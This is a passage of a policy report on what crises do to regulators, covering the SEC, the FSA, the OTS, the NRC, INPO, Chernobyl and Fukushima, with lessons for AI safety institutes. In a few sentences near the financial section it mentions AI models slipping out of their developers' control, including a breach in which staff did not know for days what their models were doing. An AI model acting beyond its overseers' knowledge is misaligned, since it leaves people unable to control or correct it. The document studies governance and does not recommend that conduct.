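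Debre and Dijkstra found no significant effect of war, but they counted only armed conflict between an organisation's own members in a particular year. Most of their models also start in 1945, after the deadliest decades for international organisations had begun. Their estimate is very imprecise because only 36 organisations in the data died. In the main model for the years after 1945, it is compatible with a wartime risk of death anywhere from a third to more than two and a half times the peacetime level, so it does not contradict the American figure of 2.6. The study does suggest that large organisations can survive shocks that kill small ones.

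Vietnam supplies 11 of the 16 war years behind the American figure, and Korea and the Persian Gulf supply the rest, so Lewis's estimate may partly reflect other events of the late 1960s and early 1970s. Lewis explains the estimate by saying that presidents reshuffle agencies to mobilise for war. If so, many of the jobs carried on in other offices.

Carpenter and Lewis found that American agencies closed more often when unemployment was higher but less often when deficits were larger. They attribute the deficit effect to the short-term cost of shutting an agency down. On their estimates, a recession that added four points to unemployment and $200 billion to the deficit would leave the risk of closure about the same. The deficit effect is less certain than the unemployment effect, because it shrank, and in one model lost statistical significance, once they controlled for the number of new agencies.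 Debre and Dijkstra found no clear effect of falling national income on international organisations.

These studies measure shocks by the year, and the shocks are mostly wars and recessions that affected all public bodies at once. An AI accident would be more like a failure in the one field that an agency regulates. Carpenter and Lewis predicted that agencies would end soon after visible failures, but they did not test this because it would have required data on scandals and hearings. Their example is the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which supervised the lenders that failed in the savings and loan crisis. Congress abolished the board after the crisis, in 1989, and divided its regulatory work among other bodies.

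### Emergency powers in constitutions

Some rules written in calm periods exist only for use in a crisis. About nine in ten national constitutions contain emergency provisions, and the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have built a dataset of them. It records how easily a government can declare an emergency and how much extra power it gains by doing so. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), they found that more people died in natural disasters where the constitution gave the executive more advantages, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. Basic human rights also suffered more after disasters where declaring an emergency was easier.

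Bjørnskov and Voigt did not expect the result on deaths. They find it most plausible that governments use disasters as a pretext for increasing their power. But countries do not receive their constitutions at random, and states that give their executives sweeping powers may also have more deaths because of poor hospitals or weak building rules. The result on rights is easier to believe, because emergency powers allow governments to suspend rights. In these cases the rule survives and officials use it, but its purpose can change, much as in the conversions Mahoney and Thelen describe.

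### Counting bodies and counting functions

When these datasets record a body as closed, its work may have continued elsewhere. Lewis notes that when the government terminates an agency, it usually transfers the work. Congress ended the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, and gave its remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board. Among Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 218 dead organisations, 101 had a successor or merged with another body. Work can also resume after a long gap. A secretariat founded in 1902 to standardise the names of drugs lapsed during the First World War, and the World Health Organization took up the task after 1948.

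A public body can stay open after it has stopped doing its job, which matters for AI governance. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, measured whether international economic organisations were active. In the sample, which runs from 1950, about 52% were alive and functioning, 38% were "zombies" that still existed but did very little, and 10% were essentially dead. Organisations whose secretariats could attract talented staff and act with some autonomy were more likely to stay active.

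Even Gray's categories do not capture every loss of function. Gray notes that some organisations stop cooperating in their original field and survive by taking on other mandates, so a busy organisation may have abandoned its original job. Gray's newer framework (2026) distinguishes four states of vitality, judged by observable behaviour over time rather than reputation.

The American studies make no comparable attempt. Carpenter and Lewis considered agencies that survive in law after budget cuts have made them ineffective, but set them aside, partly because they thought such cases were rare. Lewis did not count a simple name change as a termination. Under that rule, neither the American AI institute's renamings nor the end of its published research would count as a termination.

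The institute would also have been left out of Lewis's sample, which excludes research institutions and offices too small to be listed in the government manual, and ends in 1997. The international datasets exclude informal networks between national institutes, and none of the studies covers promises made by companies.

AI institutes are still too few and too new for a statistical study of how long they last. Ten institutes observed for three years each would give only 30 years of observation. Even if each institute had a 5% chance of closing every year, there would be about a 21% chance that none closed in that time.

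## Financial regulators after the 2008 crisis

Finance, unlike AI governance, has a detailed record of what a crisis does to regulators. The crisis of 2007–09 began with losses on subprime mortgages, which were loans to Americans with poor credit. Lenders had packaged these loans into securities and sold them around the world. When house prices fell, financial firms stopped trusting each other's assets, and several of the largest failed or needed public money. Official inquiries examined what the regulators had known and done. The examiner of one failed bank interviewed more than 250 people and reviewed about 35 million pages.

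### The SEC's voluntary supervision programme

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had legal power over the brokerage subsidiaries of the big investment banks, but not over their parent companies. In 2004 it offered them the Consolidated Supervised Entity programme. If its parent accepted SEC supervision of the whole group, a broker could use mathematical models instead of the SEC's standard formula to calculate the capital it was required to have to absorb losses.

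One reason to join was the better capital treatment. Another was European law, which restricted the European business of American firms that had no supervisor for the whole group. Bear Stearns, Goldman Sachs, Lehman Brothers, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley signed up.

The parent companies agreed to open their books to inspection, report regularly and maintain a system for controlling risk. They had to hold capital of at least 10% of their risk-weighted assets and enough cash to survive a year without unsecured loans. The SEC could impose further conditions on a firm that broke its commitments. But *SEC's Oversight of Bear Stearns and Related Entities* (2008), a report by the SEC's Office of Inspector General, found that the agency approved four of the five firms before it finished inspecting them.

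Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008 while complying with the rules. By its own figures, its capital never fell below the requirement, and its pool of cash and easily sold assets had grown from $7.6 billion in May 2007 to $21 billion early that March. Then lenders refused to lend to it even against high-quality collateral. The programme had assumed that such loans might become more expensive but would still be available. Within a week the firm needed emergency funding from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and had agreed to be bought by JPMorgan Chase.

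The inspector general's auditors found that SEC staff knew Bear Stearns held more mortgage securities than its internal limits allowed, had borrowed heavily and had risk managers who sometimes lacked expertise in mortgages. The staff did not make the firm fix these problems. An economist working on the audit concluded that the staff acted as though they could not demand more capital while the firm's capital ratio stayed above the legal minimum of 10%. The auditors did not claim that better supervision would have saved the firm.

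For the next six months the programme looked likely to grow. The SEC asked Congress to make it mandatory, sought to raise its staff from about 25 to 40 and tested firms against harsher scenarios. The SEC and the New York Fed also placed teams inside Lehman Brothers, the firm most like Bear Stearns. *Public Policy Issues Raised by the Report of the Lehman Bankruptcy Examiner* (Valukas, 2010) describes what the SEC did about Lehman's promises and reports.

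| What Lehman told the SEC | What happened | The SEC's response |
|---|---|---|
| Its limit on total risk was binding | In October 2007 it was more than 20% over a limit it had recently raised; it later raised the limit again | Asked whether staff had reported the breach to the right managers |
| It was acting as if limits on single deals were in force | By July 2007 it had committed to about 30 deals above the limit | Did not enforce the limit |
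| Stress tests showed losses below $4 billion | The tests left out commercial property; with the missing assets included, losses reached $9.4 billion in one test and $13.4 billion in another | Did not require new tests |
| Its cash pool was about $40 billion in June 2008 | The pool included a $2 billion deposit that it could not withdraw without disrupting its business | Disapproved, but did not make Lehman correct or disclose it |

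The other agencies left the matter to the SEC. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury told Valukas that the SEC was Lehman's regulator. Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, told him that the agency had legal jurisdiction only over Lehman's brokerage subsidiary. Yet in February 2008 Cox had told the Senate that the programme allowed the SEC to act quickly on weakness in a parent company.

Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The same day, Bank of America announced its purchase of Merrill Lynch, and six days later the Federal Reserve approved applications from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies under its supervision. This left the SEC's CSE programme with no independent investment banks to supervise, and by 26 September SEC chairman Christopher Cox was ending it. In his *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program* (2008), he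 said that "voluntary regulation does not work" because firms could withdraw at will, which weakened the SEC's mandate.

That explanation is only partly convincing. Firms had good reason to stay in the programme, since leaving would have put them under European supervision, and the SEC's own lawyers acknowledged that its staff had broad authority over Lehman. Mary Schapiro, Cox's successor, blamed the SEC's management as well as the law. In *Testimony Concerning the Lehman Brothers Examiner's Report* (2010), she said the programme ended with a staff of about 21, of whom 10 monitored the firms. Courthouse News reported that she admitted at the same hearing that the agency could have pushed its authority further. Compulsory supervision had not worked well either. In *Testimony Concerning Turmoil in U.S. Credit Markets* (2008), Cox noted that a dozen banks and thrifts had failed that year, even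 though the law required them to accept supervision.

This programme is the closest of the financial cases to a voluntary AI commitment. Lehman set its own limits and raised them when they restricted its business, and an AI company can do the same with the thresholds in its safety framework. Lehman's managers began to disregard the limit on single deals in late 2006, because they had lost profitable business by following it. This fits Rotemberg and Saloner's argument that the temptation to break a promise is greatest in a boom, although Lehman was loosening its own rule rather than an agreement with rivals. The limits had already lost much of their force when the crisis came.

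The SEC's programme ended, but the Federal Reserve took over supervision of the two surviving independent firms. Unlike the SEC, it had statutory authority to supervise them.

### Britain's three-way agreement

Britain's arrangement failed for a different reason. From 1997 the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual firms, the Bank of England watched over the financial system and could lend in an emergency, and the Treasury handled legislation and public money. They set out these roles in a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement without the force of law. They updated it in March 2006, and the Bank of England's *Memorandum of Understanding for Financial Stability* (2006) called the existing framework "robust and effective". The new *Memorandum of Understanding* (2006) required each authority to have "unambiguous and well-defined responsibilities".

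The authorities already knew, from financial crisis simulations they had run since 2004, that they needed to work out who would deal with a large insolvent firm, and how. According to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), the Treasury did not consider this a priority while the economy was doing well. It began a project in early 2007 and planned to consult the public that autumn.

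Northern Rock, the UK's fifth-largest mortgage lender, ran into trouble first. It had relied on borrowing from other financial institutions, and in August 2007 they stopped lending. According to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*, the BBC reported on the evening of 13 September that the bank had asked for emergency support. Customers queued outside its branches the next day and withdrew £4.6 billion within a few days. The run slowed only after the Treasury announced on 17 September that it would guarantee deposits.

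Each authority had a job in those four days. The FSA knew the bank, the Bank of England provided the loan, and the Treasury authorised it. But the memorandum did not put anyone clearly in charge or include a plan for what to tell the public. The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for taking days rather than hours to finalise and announce the loan, and for failing to prepare the guarantee. It also found that the FSA had "systematically failed" to stop the bank from endangering the financial system.

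The law offered few usable options, so better leadership would not have been enough. If Northern Rock had gone into ordinary insolvency, depositors would have waited months for their money. Winding it down would also have been slow, because the bank closed accounts by hand and expected this to take as long as 10 to 12 weeks, with errors in a quarter of cases. The government had no law allowing it to take over the bank and had not drafted one. Parliament passed one in February 2008, five months after the run. When another lender, Bradford & Bingley, got into difficulty that September, the Treasury could use the new powers immediately.

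In a January 2008 report, the Treasury Committee advised against dismantling the three-way system. The Labour government kept it, and the Banking Act 2009 created a permanent procedure for failing banks. When ministers proposed further changes in July 2009, the committee called them largely cosmetic. It complained that no one had been formally responsible for financial stability before the crisis and that many bodies now were, according to the UK Parliament's *Report on banking regulation and supervision* (2009).

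The Conservative-led coalition that took office after the 2010 election abolished the FSA and split its work between two regulators. HM Treasury's *A new approach to financial regulation* (2012) set out the plan in detail. A Prudential Regulation Authority inside the Bank of England would check whether banks and insurers were sound, and a separate Financial Conduct Authority would oversee how firms treated their customers. A new committee at the Bank would watch for risks to the whole financial system. The plan also gave the Chancellor power to direct the Bank in a crisis that put public money at risk, because the question "who is in charge?" had no satisfactory answer in the last crisis.

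The new bodies opened in April 2013, five and a half years after the run. The crisis discredited the FSA, but the change of government led to its abolition, since Labour had chosen to repair the system rather than replace it. The FSA's successors continued its supervisory work with clearer responsibilities and new powers. The authorities also kept using memoranda. The *Memorandum Of Understanding On Financial Crisis Management*, which Mondo Visione carried in 2025, is an agreement between the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority that now operates alongside statutory powers.

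### The Office of Thrift Supervision

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had more legal power than the SEC but did no better, which suggests that a lack of power was not the SEC's only problem. Congress created the OTS in 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, to supervise thrifts, which are savings banks that mainly lend for housing. The agency could order a thrift to raise capital or stop a dangerous practice, and it had the earlier crisis to learn from.

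The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, and Washington Mutual, the largest thrift, supplied more than a tenth of them. A bank could choose a different regulator by changing its type of charter, as Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, did when it moved to the OTS in 2007. A regulator therefore risked losing income by being strict and could attract institutions by being lenient.

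The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), counted more than 500 serious deficiencies that the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had identified at Washington Mutual and its subprime lender, Long Beach, between 2004 and 2008. The deficiencies included weak lending standards, high error rates and poor appraisals of the homes behind the loans, and many recurred from one examination to the next. Washington Mutual failed on 25 September 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history.

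Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform after the crisis. Its duties, including the supervision of thrifts, passed in 2011 to three older agencies: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation.

The OTS's repeated findings without effective action are consistent with capture, and its fees from the banks it supervised gave it a motive. The fees probably made it more lenient, but they cannot explain the whole failure. The OCC also depended on fees from the banks it supervised, and Congress gave it more work. Many regulators with other sources of income also failed to restrain mortgage lending. The 500 findings are more troubling for AI governance, because much of a safety institute's work is to find problems and write them down. An institute could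 do this well and still have little effect if nobody has both the power and the will to act on what it finds.

### Emergency lending and the Financial Stability Board

The Federal Reserve had a much older emergency power. A 1932 amendment to its founding act allowed it, in "unusual and exigent circumstances", to lend to businesses that were not banks. It had made no such loans since 1936, but in 2008 the power became one of the most important tools of the crisis. The Fed used it to support the sale of Bear Stearns, lend to investment banks and rescue the insurer AIG. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Governmental Rescues of "Too-Big-To-Fail" Financial Institutions* (2010) covers all three uses.

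The Federal Reserve used its emergency lending power so heavily in the 2008 crisis that the power became controversial. Many in Congress objected that the central bank had rescued particular companies without a vote. Dodd-Frank kept the power but allowed only programmes open to a broad group of borrowers, barred loans to insolvent firms and required the Treasury Secretary's approval. This contradicts a simple version of Higgs's ratchet, in which governments keep much of the power they take in an emergency. The narrower power still worked in 2020, when the Federal Reserve used it to set up several lending programmes during the pandemic.

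The international case is the most encouraging. After the Asian financial crisis, the G7 countries set up the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, where finance ministries, central banks and regulators could compare risks. It had a small secretariat and could only make recommendations. In the months after Bear Stearns collapsed, it was among the groups that called for stronger standards on capital, liquidity and risk management. In April 2009 the leaders of the G20, a larger group that includes China, India and Brazil, turned the Forum into the Financial Stability Board, with more members, a broader mandate and a formal charter.

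The Board monitors weaknesses in the financial system, coordinates the bodies that write standards and publishes reviews of how well its members apply them, but it still cannot compel a country to do anything. Even so, the crisis clearly strengthened the institution, which kept the Forum's job and gained the means to do it better. It probably helped that the Forum had advised rather than supervised, so nobody could hold it responsible for a particular failed bank.

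### How much of the strengthening lasted

Chatham House interprets the 2008 crisis as evidence that crises mainly empower existing institutions. It attributes the successful response to four conditions: the crisis hurt all the major economies at once, experts understood how it spread, capable institutions were already in place, and emergency powers allowed a few officials to act quickly. The response produced the Financial Stability Board, Dodd-Frank and Basel III, whose international standards require banks to hold more and better capital.

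This is true of the rules but not of all the institutions. The SEC's programme, the FSA and the OTS existed before the crisis, and none survived it. The bodies directly responsible for the failed firms lost their work to central banks and finance ministries, which had money, legal authority and long histories. An AI safety institute could likewise fail to survive a crisis, even one that leads to much stronger AI governance.

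Governments later weakened some of the new rules and delayed others. Dodd-Frank had automatically applied stricter supervision to American banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018 Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion and left the Federal Reserve to decide which rules smaller banks should face. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023 after a run much faster than Northern Rock's. A review by the Federal Reserve concluded that its looser approach after the 2018 law had impeded effective supervision. The United States, the European Union and Britain also missed the agreed date of January 2023 for applying the last major part of Basel III.

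Preparation for crises also faded. British MPs later complained that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority were running too few crisis simulations, according to the BBC's *Is the Treasury prepared for the next crash?*. The authorities should have recognised this weakness, since the exercises before 2007 had found the right problem and nobody had fixed it in time.

Later rollbacks did not return banks to the rules of 2007. Large banks still hold far more capital than they did then, and Britain and the United States kept their new procedures for winding down failing firms. The crisis strengthened global rules, but they later weakened where they were costly to banks and where memories of the crisis had faded. Chatham House also points out that poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them, so the stronger rules were not always fairer.

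### Where the parallel with AI fails

The greatest difference between the 2008 crisis and an AI crisis is that the banks needed money from the state. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley accepted a stricter supervisor within days of Lehman's bankruptcy because becoming bank holding companies gave them secure access to the Federal Reserve's support. Governments could attach conditions to their help. An AI company that has lost control of a model may have plenty of cash and need nothing from the government. The government may even need the company, if its engineers are the only people who understand what has happened.

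A run on a bank is also hard to hide. The queues outside Northern Rock forced ministers to act over a weekend, whereas in the Hugging Face breach OpenAI's own staff did not know for several days what their models were doing. Finance ministries broadly agreed on how banks fail, but governments don't have a comparable understanding of AI accidents. An accident that hurts one country might also look like an opportunity to its rivals. Two of Chatham House's four conditions, shared harm and clear causes, could therefore be missing.

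Finance also had strong institutions ready to take over. When the SEC's programme collapsed, the Federal Reserve already supervised large banking groups and had the staff and income to supervise two more. If a government closed its AI safety institute, the obvious successors would be intelligence agencies, cybersecurity agencies or product regulators. Each could do part of the institute's work, but none has long experience of testing advanced models for the public's benefit. The work would therefore be less likely to continue after the institute closed than supervision was after the SEC's programme ended.

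## Nuclear regulators after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

After a nuclear accident, governments had to repair their regulator or build a new one, because nuclear power had no counterpart to the central banks that took over from failed financial supervisors. The three best-known accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, happened under very different governments and had very different consequences for the regulators involved.

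### How the American regulator survived

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from one of its reactors. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, and later studies found no clear harm to the health of people nearby. In *Three Mile Island*, J. Samuel Walker, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), nevertheless calls the accident the most important event in the history of American nuclear regulation.

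The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was four years old at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress separated the two jobs in 1974. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which President Carter set up under the mathematician John Kemeny, found that the separation had not changed the agency's priorities. One serving NRC commissioner said the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The NRC was preoccupied with licensing plants. If a safety problem affected several of them, staff could label it "generic" and license each plant without solving it.

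In *Three Mile Island* (1980), Congress's auditors, the GAO, reviewed eight investigations of the accident and reported that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut the emergency water, but they noticed the mistake in time. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to send out clearer instructions, but the operators at Three Mile Island never received them.

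The Kemeny Commission wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator who answered to the president. Carter instead kept the five commissioners, announced in December 1979 that he would replace the chairman, and in 1980 gave the chairman more authority over the staff. The agency probably survived for several reasons. The accident had hurt few people, if any. Congress had already made the obvious reform in 1974, when it separated regulation from promotion. The NRC was also the only civilian body with enough reactor engineers to manage the emergency, and Carter had relied on one of its officials, Harold Denton, as his representative at the plant.

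The NRC's mandate stayed the same, and it already had the power to close a plant, but it began using its authority differently. It granted no full-power licence until August 1980, stationed its own inspectors permanently at plants, and required emergency plans for the surrounding area. By the before-and-after test, the accident strengthened the NRC, although less than Kemeny wanted.

The NRC's independence is harder to judge. In 1987 a House subcommittee published a report on the agency's "coziness" with the industry. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's lid. The NRC had suspected cracking but let the plant postpone an inspection for several weeks, and its inspector general concluded that it did so largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and set deadlines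 for licensing decisions, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners. Neither step followed an accident. The NRC came through its crisis well and lost some of its independence much later, in a calm period.

### An inspectorate run by the industry

Nuclear utilities responded to Three Mile Island by creating their own regulator, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which opened in December 1979. They had evidently started while they still had reason to fear what the Kemeny commission would recommend, because its report, published in October, already mentioned the "recently created" institute. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, instead treats INPO as an answer to the Kemeny commission's call for the industry to police itself.

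*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is the standard study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The title comes from a speech by Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told other utility chiefs that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". Because electricity has other sources, a second accident at any plant might have led the country to close every nuclear plant. Officials told Rees that before 1979 each utility had behaved like an island.

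INPO's main tool is inspection. In 2010 a team of about 20 visited each site every two years. A third of the members were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third were working engineers and managers who joined for one inspection and could not come from the company under review. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and at least a week writing up its findings. INPO matched the industry's salaries, which helped it avoid the gap in expertise that many government inspectorates have.

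Each site then received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all the nuclear utilities privately and showed them all the grades. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. One chief executive told Rees that the owners of the best plants "puff up" while those at the bottom feel uneasy, and called the method "management by embarrassment". The other executives had good reason to care about a struggling plant. They sat on INPO's board and could offer to lend the plant their own staff.

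Insurance gave utilities a financial reason to earn good grades from INPO, as well as the wish to avoid embarrassment. Utilities insure their plants against damage and lost output through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company they own, which charged less to insure plants with better grades. Its staff could look at the grades in INPO's office but could not take copies. A utility that left INPO had to tell the insurer and show that it had arranged equivalent oversight. No utility had left by 2011, and if one had, the insurer's board would probably have considered cancelling its cover.

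In the repeated game described earlier, inspections make it hard to break a promise secretly, and the insurer makes breaking one expensive. INPO was also willing to be unpopular. In its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

INPO's best-known success also shows how much it depended on the government. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators sometimes slept on duty. A second evaluation a year later found much the same. INPO's president then wrote a stern letter and met privately with the utility's executives, but the next evaluation still found many problems. The NRC ordered the plant to close in 1987. The utility wrote a recovery plan, a panel of industry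 executives convened by INPO condemned it, and in 1988 the company's board pushed its top managers into early retirement. INPO's private pressure had failed for more than two years, and the panel's criticism had much more force once the plant was shut and losing money.

INPO deliberately keeps its plant evaluations confidential. At first it circulated them throughout the industry to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of them and found them so tactful that they were plainly "pulling their punches", because chief executives worried about the risks of a damning document. INPO then sent each report only to the plant's owner, and James Ellis, who later headed the institute, credited confidentiality with making discussions franker. The public cannot check this claim. A campaign group sued the NRC for copies of the reports, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could withhold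 them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and did not normally publish them. INPO does tell the NRC if it finds serious problems at a particular plant.

Critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, have also called it a conflict of interest that the industry pays for its own inspectors. The Union has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants too leniently. INPO's founders considered appointing a board from outside the industry but decided that utilities would not accept its authority.

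American plants became much more reliable after 1979. Taylor and Wolak (2012) report in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* that reactors produced less than 50% of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. They also cite a statistical study showing that the risk of an unplanned shutdown was falling before the accident and fell faster afterwards, especially at the plants that had been worst. Some of the gain at those plants may be a return to the average. In the same years, the NRC was changing its rules, companies with more experience were buying up plants, and state regulators began to reward high output. Nobody has cleanly separated INPO's contribution from these other factors.

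Other industries have found the model hard to copy. Chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. It also relied on peer pressure, but in its early years it had no outside inspections and rarely punished members. The economists Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its American members were reducing pollution more slowly than comparable non-members. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the national commission recommended a body like INPO for offshore drilling and warned that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobby group, should not run it. In 2011 the companies set up their Center for Offshore Safety within the institute.

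Writers disagree about what made nuclear utilities different. The blogger Devanney credits the Price-Anderson Act, the law on liability for nuclear accidents, because it required every reactor owner to contribute if an accident anywhere cost more than the insurance covered. But in 1979 the maximum contribution was only $5 million per reactor, which was small for a utility. Fear of losing the whole industry is a better explanation. Utilities also seldom competed with each other for customers, so they had little to lose by sharing what they learned.

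Taylor and Wolak think that the second condition has weakened. A reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour to run. When regulators set the price of electricity, its owner gained little by running it when its safety was in doubt. Many plants now sell into wholesale markets, where the price was usually $50 to $60 in 2012 but could reach $3,000 in a shortage. At $55, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $40,000 an hour above its running costs, and at $3,000 it earns nearly $3 million. An owner who doubts a reactor's safety therefore has far more reason to keep it running during a shortage. The AI companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 are in a similar position, since they compete for the same customers and can gain a great deal by releasing a model early.

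### Chernobyl and the duty to tell other countries

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. At a special session on 24–26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two treaties, one on notifying other countries of an accident and one on providing help after an accident. The notification treaty came into force on 27 October, six months after the explosion, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. The assistance treaty followed in February 1987.

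Negotiators could work so fast partly because they already had texts. After Three Mile Island the IAEA had considered treaties of this kind, but governments preferred non-binding guidelines. The agency published guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. Government experts worked from these and finished both draft treaties in about four weeks in the summer of 1986. Chernobyl made governments willing to be bound, but most of the content came from the earlier guidelines. This is the clearest case in the nuclear record of Kingdon's policy window.

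The full text, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), leaves much for the country that had the accident to decide.

| Matter | What states must do | What they may choose |
|---|---|---|
| Which accidents | Report a release, or a likely one, that may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" for another state | Report other accidents, such as those involving nuclear weapons |
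| Speed | Notify the IAEA and the countries at risk "forthwith" | Decide when the evidence is strong enough, since the treaty gives no deadline in hours |
| Content | Give the time, place, cause, expected course and measurements, as far as they have them | Mark information as confidential |
| Contact | Keep a contact point open at all times | |
| Disputes | Negotiate | Refuse, when joining, to accept arbitration or the International Court of Justice |

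The notification treaty contains no penalty and gives the IAEA no right to inspect. It also sets no radiation level at which the duty to report begins, so the government with the most to hide is the first to judge whether it must report an accident. The assistance treaty is even looser, because a country asked for help must promptly say whether it can give any but doesn't have to give it.

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, but no government reported a release. Scientists who pooled the measurements concluded in 2019 that it had most likely come from the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia. Russian authorities denied this. The doses in other countries were tiny, so Russia might not have broken the treaty even if the scientists are right. A duty to report only accidents with significant effects abroad can miss the ones experts would most like to learn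 from.

After Chernobyl, the IAEA was clearly stronger on paper. It gained a legal role as the hub for accident reports, under a treaty that 136 countries and organisations had joined by the Nuclear Energy Agency's count, and it opened an emergency centre that still operates. The effect on Soviet institutions was less clear. In July 1986 the government created a new ministry to run its nuclear power plants, and in 1989 it merged its nuclear inspectorate with the general industrial one. The Soviet Union dissolved two years later, so the accident's long-term effect on the inspectorate cannot be isolated.

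Chernobyl also led operators abroad to adopt the INPO model. In 1989 operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow to review each other's plants. They had the same motive as the American utilities, since the explosion had turned voters against nuclear power even in countries with no Soviet reactors.

### Fukushima

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the outside power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami flooded its underground switchboards and emergency generators (Suzuki 2026, *Issues for the Second Independent Accident Investigation*). Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

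In July 2012 NAIIC, the first independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament, called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the two. NAIIC found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. In the 1990s another official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had asked utilities to help draft the explanation of why they didn't need to prepare for a long blackout. NAIIC also described how the utilities' federation lobbied against rules that would have forced changes at existing plants.

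This comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's strict test for capture. The investigators could gather the evidence because parliament had given them the power to demand documents. Few people who allege capture have that power.

An emergency arrangement that Japan had made after an earlier accident also failed. In 1999 workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura accidentally set off a nuclear chain reaction, and two of them died. Parliament then passed an emergency law under which the government set up "off-site centres" near nuclear plants, where national and local officials and the operator would run the response together. The centre for Fukushima Daiichi was about 5 km from the plant. The earthquake knocked out its power and most of its communications, and many of the officials who should have gone there never arrived. It had no filters to keep out radioactive particles, although another ministry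 had recommended them in 2009. On 15 March the staff abandoned it for the prefectural office in Fukushima city. None of the annual drills had included an earthquake that damaged both the centre and the reactors.

The government had also spent more than 10 billion yen on SPEEDI, a computer system that forecast where radiation would travel. The loss of power cut off the data it needed on what the reactors were releasing, so technicians entered an assumed release and ran the forecasts anyway. The results could show the direction of the plume but not its strength. Officials gave them to the American military on 14 March and to the Japanese public on 23 March. By then, many residents of the town of Namie had fled north-west, into the path of the heaviest fallout.

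Investigators disagreed about how much this mattered. NAIIC doubted that forecasts without real data could have guided the first evacuations, while the government's inquiry thought the forecast direction alone would have helped people choose a better route. Namie's residents have the stronger case, because they had to decide which way to go with no information. But NAIIC's caution explains why Japan's new regulator stopped relying on the system for evacuations in 2014 and used measured radiation instead.

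NISA lasted 18 months after the accident. Its reputation got worse in July 2011, when a utility revealed that NISA had asked it to arrange friendly questions at a public meeting on nuclear power. The next month the cabinet decided to take regulation out of the economy ministry. Its bill would have left ministers some control, but the opposition parties insisted on a commission with legal independence. Parliament passed the law in June 2012, about two weeks before NAIIC reported, so NAIIC's findings on capture cannot have caused the reform, even if they justify it. The Nuclear Regulation Authority opened on 19 September 2012.

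The before-and-after test clearly shows that Japan strengthened nuclear regulation when it replaced NISA, even though most of the new authority's first staff came from the old regulators. Its only job is regulation, whereas NISA also served a ministry with an interest in building reactors. The new authority can require old plants to meet new standards, which Japanese law had not previously allowed. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and it broadcasts its meetings.

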